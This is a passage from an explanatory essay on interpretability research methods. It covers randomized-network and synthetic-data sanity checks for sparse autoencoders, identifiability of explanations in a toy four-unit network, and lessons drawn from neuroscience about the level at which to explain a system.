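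One measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as expected if the network builds up abstract concepts, while in random networks features stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the common scores are insufficient, not that autoencoders find nothing.

Reproducibility across training runs is another way to tell a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable group of features collapsed, although descriptions of the features could still score well. This check requires many training runs, while description scores need only one.

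In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using trained language models and randomizing part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, and the weights that determine when each feature becomes active in another. In the loosest version, the feature directions could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. If the usual scores reflect the discovery of real features, these partly random autoencoders should do much worse than normal ones.

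In the paper's main comparison, the handicapped autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of their descriptions, and 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept, such as sentiment, from a single feature. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it says about the language spoken there, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

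The near-ties on editing came from the loosest version, and 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Reconstruction also got worse, and one type of autoencoder explained 58 percent of the variance instead of 85 percent. The single-feature test is the most worrying, because in at least one comparison completely fixed random directions did as well as learned ones (0.70 each). An autoencoder of this size has 73,728 features, and for almost any concept, some of them will track it by chance, much as some places in the salmon tracked emotions. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

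*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely comparing trained networks with randomized ones. A researcher could run an analysis on the trained network and on 20 randomized copies. If training made no difference to the result, the trained network would score highest of the 21 by luck a little under 5 percent of the time. Neuroscientists can shuffle their recordings, but they can't make 20 copies of a monkey's brain with randomized connections.

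### Tests with a known answer

Tests on random networks can expose false findings, but they can't show whether a method finds the right features when features exist. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also created artificial activations from 3,200 features with known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They tested four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at once.

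When every feature was equally common, one of the four types of autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they still accounted for about two-thirds of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, the best autoencoder recovered 43 percent of them and the others between 7 and 9 percent. All four found mainly the most common features, yet each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. A researcher who saw only how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations could not have known that most of the features were missing.

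The population analysis of the microprocessor had the same bias, since it detected the clock but missed the single bits that distinguish one instruction from another. A rare feature can likewise matter a lot when it is active.

These tests are limited because the correct answer is known only when somebody has constructed the system, and constructed systems may not resemble trained ones. The artificial features were active independently of one another, whereas in real text a mention of Paris makes a mention of France more likely. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. They may be right, but correlations can also make the correct answer unclear. Elhage and colleagues found that networks sometimes merge features that always occur together, which could then count as one feature or two. The correct features of a trained language model aren't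 known, so success on constructed data is necessary for trusting a method but doesn't guarantee that it works on a trained model.

### Choices that remain when nothing is hidden

Hu and colleagues argue that every inference about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it. They cite work on activation patching, a technique that replaces activations during a run. The results in that work varied with how researchers corrupted the input and which measure they used to score the effect. The invented four-unit network has no noise and no hidden parts, but conclusions about it still depend on such choices.

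| Choice | Option | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to test | All four cases | Unit 2 is active when both inputs are on |
| | Leave out the case of both | Unit 2 is never active and seems useless |
| How to remove unit 1 | Set it to zero | Every answer is still right |
| | Set it to its average, 1 | The answer is wrong when neither input is on |
| How to score the removal (setting unit 1 to zero) | Count right answers | No effect |
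| | Measure the output | It falls by half when one input is on |
| How to divide the network | Units 1 and 2 together | "At least one, but not both" |
| | Units 3 and 4 together | "A alone or B alone" |

A different choice in any of these rows can reverse the finding, and more precise data would not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formalizes the problem by scoring an explanation e on a set of questions about the network:

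L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives),

where D measures the size of the disagreement. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest score. (An analyst may agree in advance to treat certain candidates as equivalent, such as those that differ only in a rotation of the axes.)

If we ask only which answer the four-unit network gives to each input, both two-unit accounts have a score of zero, and so does a third account in which the network uses both methods at once. The accounts differ when we ask how the answers change after we set one unit to zero. Losing unit 1 changes nothing, which contradicts the account based on units 1 and 2. Losing unit 2 makes the network answer "yes" when both inputs are on, which contradicts the account based on units 3 and 4. That account also makes wrong predictions for the loss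 of unit 3 or unit 4. Only the third account predicts all four results.

Asking richer questions can therefore decide between explanations when better measurements can't, and removing questions can never break a tie between explanations that answer them all correctly. But the ranking includes only the explanations that someone has proposed. Without the third account, the one based on units 1 and 2 would have ranked first with one wrong prediction out of four. That error would have been the only sign that a better explanation was missing, which is a good reason to report remaining errors, as the paper recommends.

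All these experiments require the model's weights. Anyone can download GPT-2 or Pythia, but a company that sells access to a closed model typically lets outsiders only send it text and read its replies. Outsiders can therefore ask only about inputs and outputs, and the three accounts of the four-unit network answer those questions equally well. They also can't repeat Anthropic's experiments on word directions in the same model unless the company gives them access to its internals. In this respect, a closed model is less accessible to these researchers than a monkey's brain, where they could record with an electrode.

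### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues warn that researchers often assume a behavior is organized at whatever level their method gave good results. They propose treating the choice of a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a population pattern as a hypothesis to test against neighboring levels. A researcher who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without that unit, and one who finds a population pattern should check whether a few units are enough to produce the behavior. Arora and colleagues did something close to this second check when they found that 200 single units could handle verb agreement, which researchers had expected to require directions.

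Finding information at one level doesn't show that the system uses it there. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could identify an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people categorized the object. Removing a part isn't conclusive either. When researchers delete one of a language model's attention heads (components that draw information from earlier words), later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input. If removing a part has little effect, the part might be unimportant, or the model might have a good backup for it, as the four-unit network has for unit 1.

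Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think that researchers often pick a level of description because earlier studies did. They recommend explaining a system at several levels, an approach that David Marr helped introduce. A full explanation covers what the system does and why, how it does it step by step, and which parts carry out the steps. Findings at each level narrow the possible explanations at the others. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood those circuits much better once they had proposed the computational steps that processing speech requires.

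Vilas and colleagues also doubt that anyone can begin with complete data and no theory. Someone who sets out to describe a network's smallest parts has already assumed which parts count, which behaviors to examine and which changes to make. They say that mapping the brain's connections was supposed to lead from low-level descriptions to explanations of cognition but has mostly failed to, partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to a single function. Jonas and Kording faced a similar problem with the microprocessor, since they couldn't tell from its complete wiring diagram that they should look for an adder.

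However, describing a system at several levels is not always enough to choose between explanations. The two-unit accounts of the invented network agree about what it does and differ only in the steps. Researchers would still need to delete some units to tell which one is right.

Researchers arguably needn't choose between competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation only has to predict and control a system well enough for some purpose. They point out that classical mechanics has two forms, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists lose nothing by keeping both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also leans toward this practical view, but adds that someone who believes in a single true algorithm has even more reason to care about identifiability, since they need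 evidence that singles it out.

The comparison with mechanics fits some disputes about brains better than others. The circle and the wiring of the fly's compass are two ways of writing the same equations, so a Sherringtonian and a Hopfieldian who accept both and disagree only about which comes first would predict the same result for every experiment. But the claim that a few command cells drive an area and the claim that its neurons are largely interchangeable predict different results when someone silences those cells. Researchers can run the equivalent experiment on an artificial network in seconds, but only if someone has thought of both explanations.
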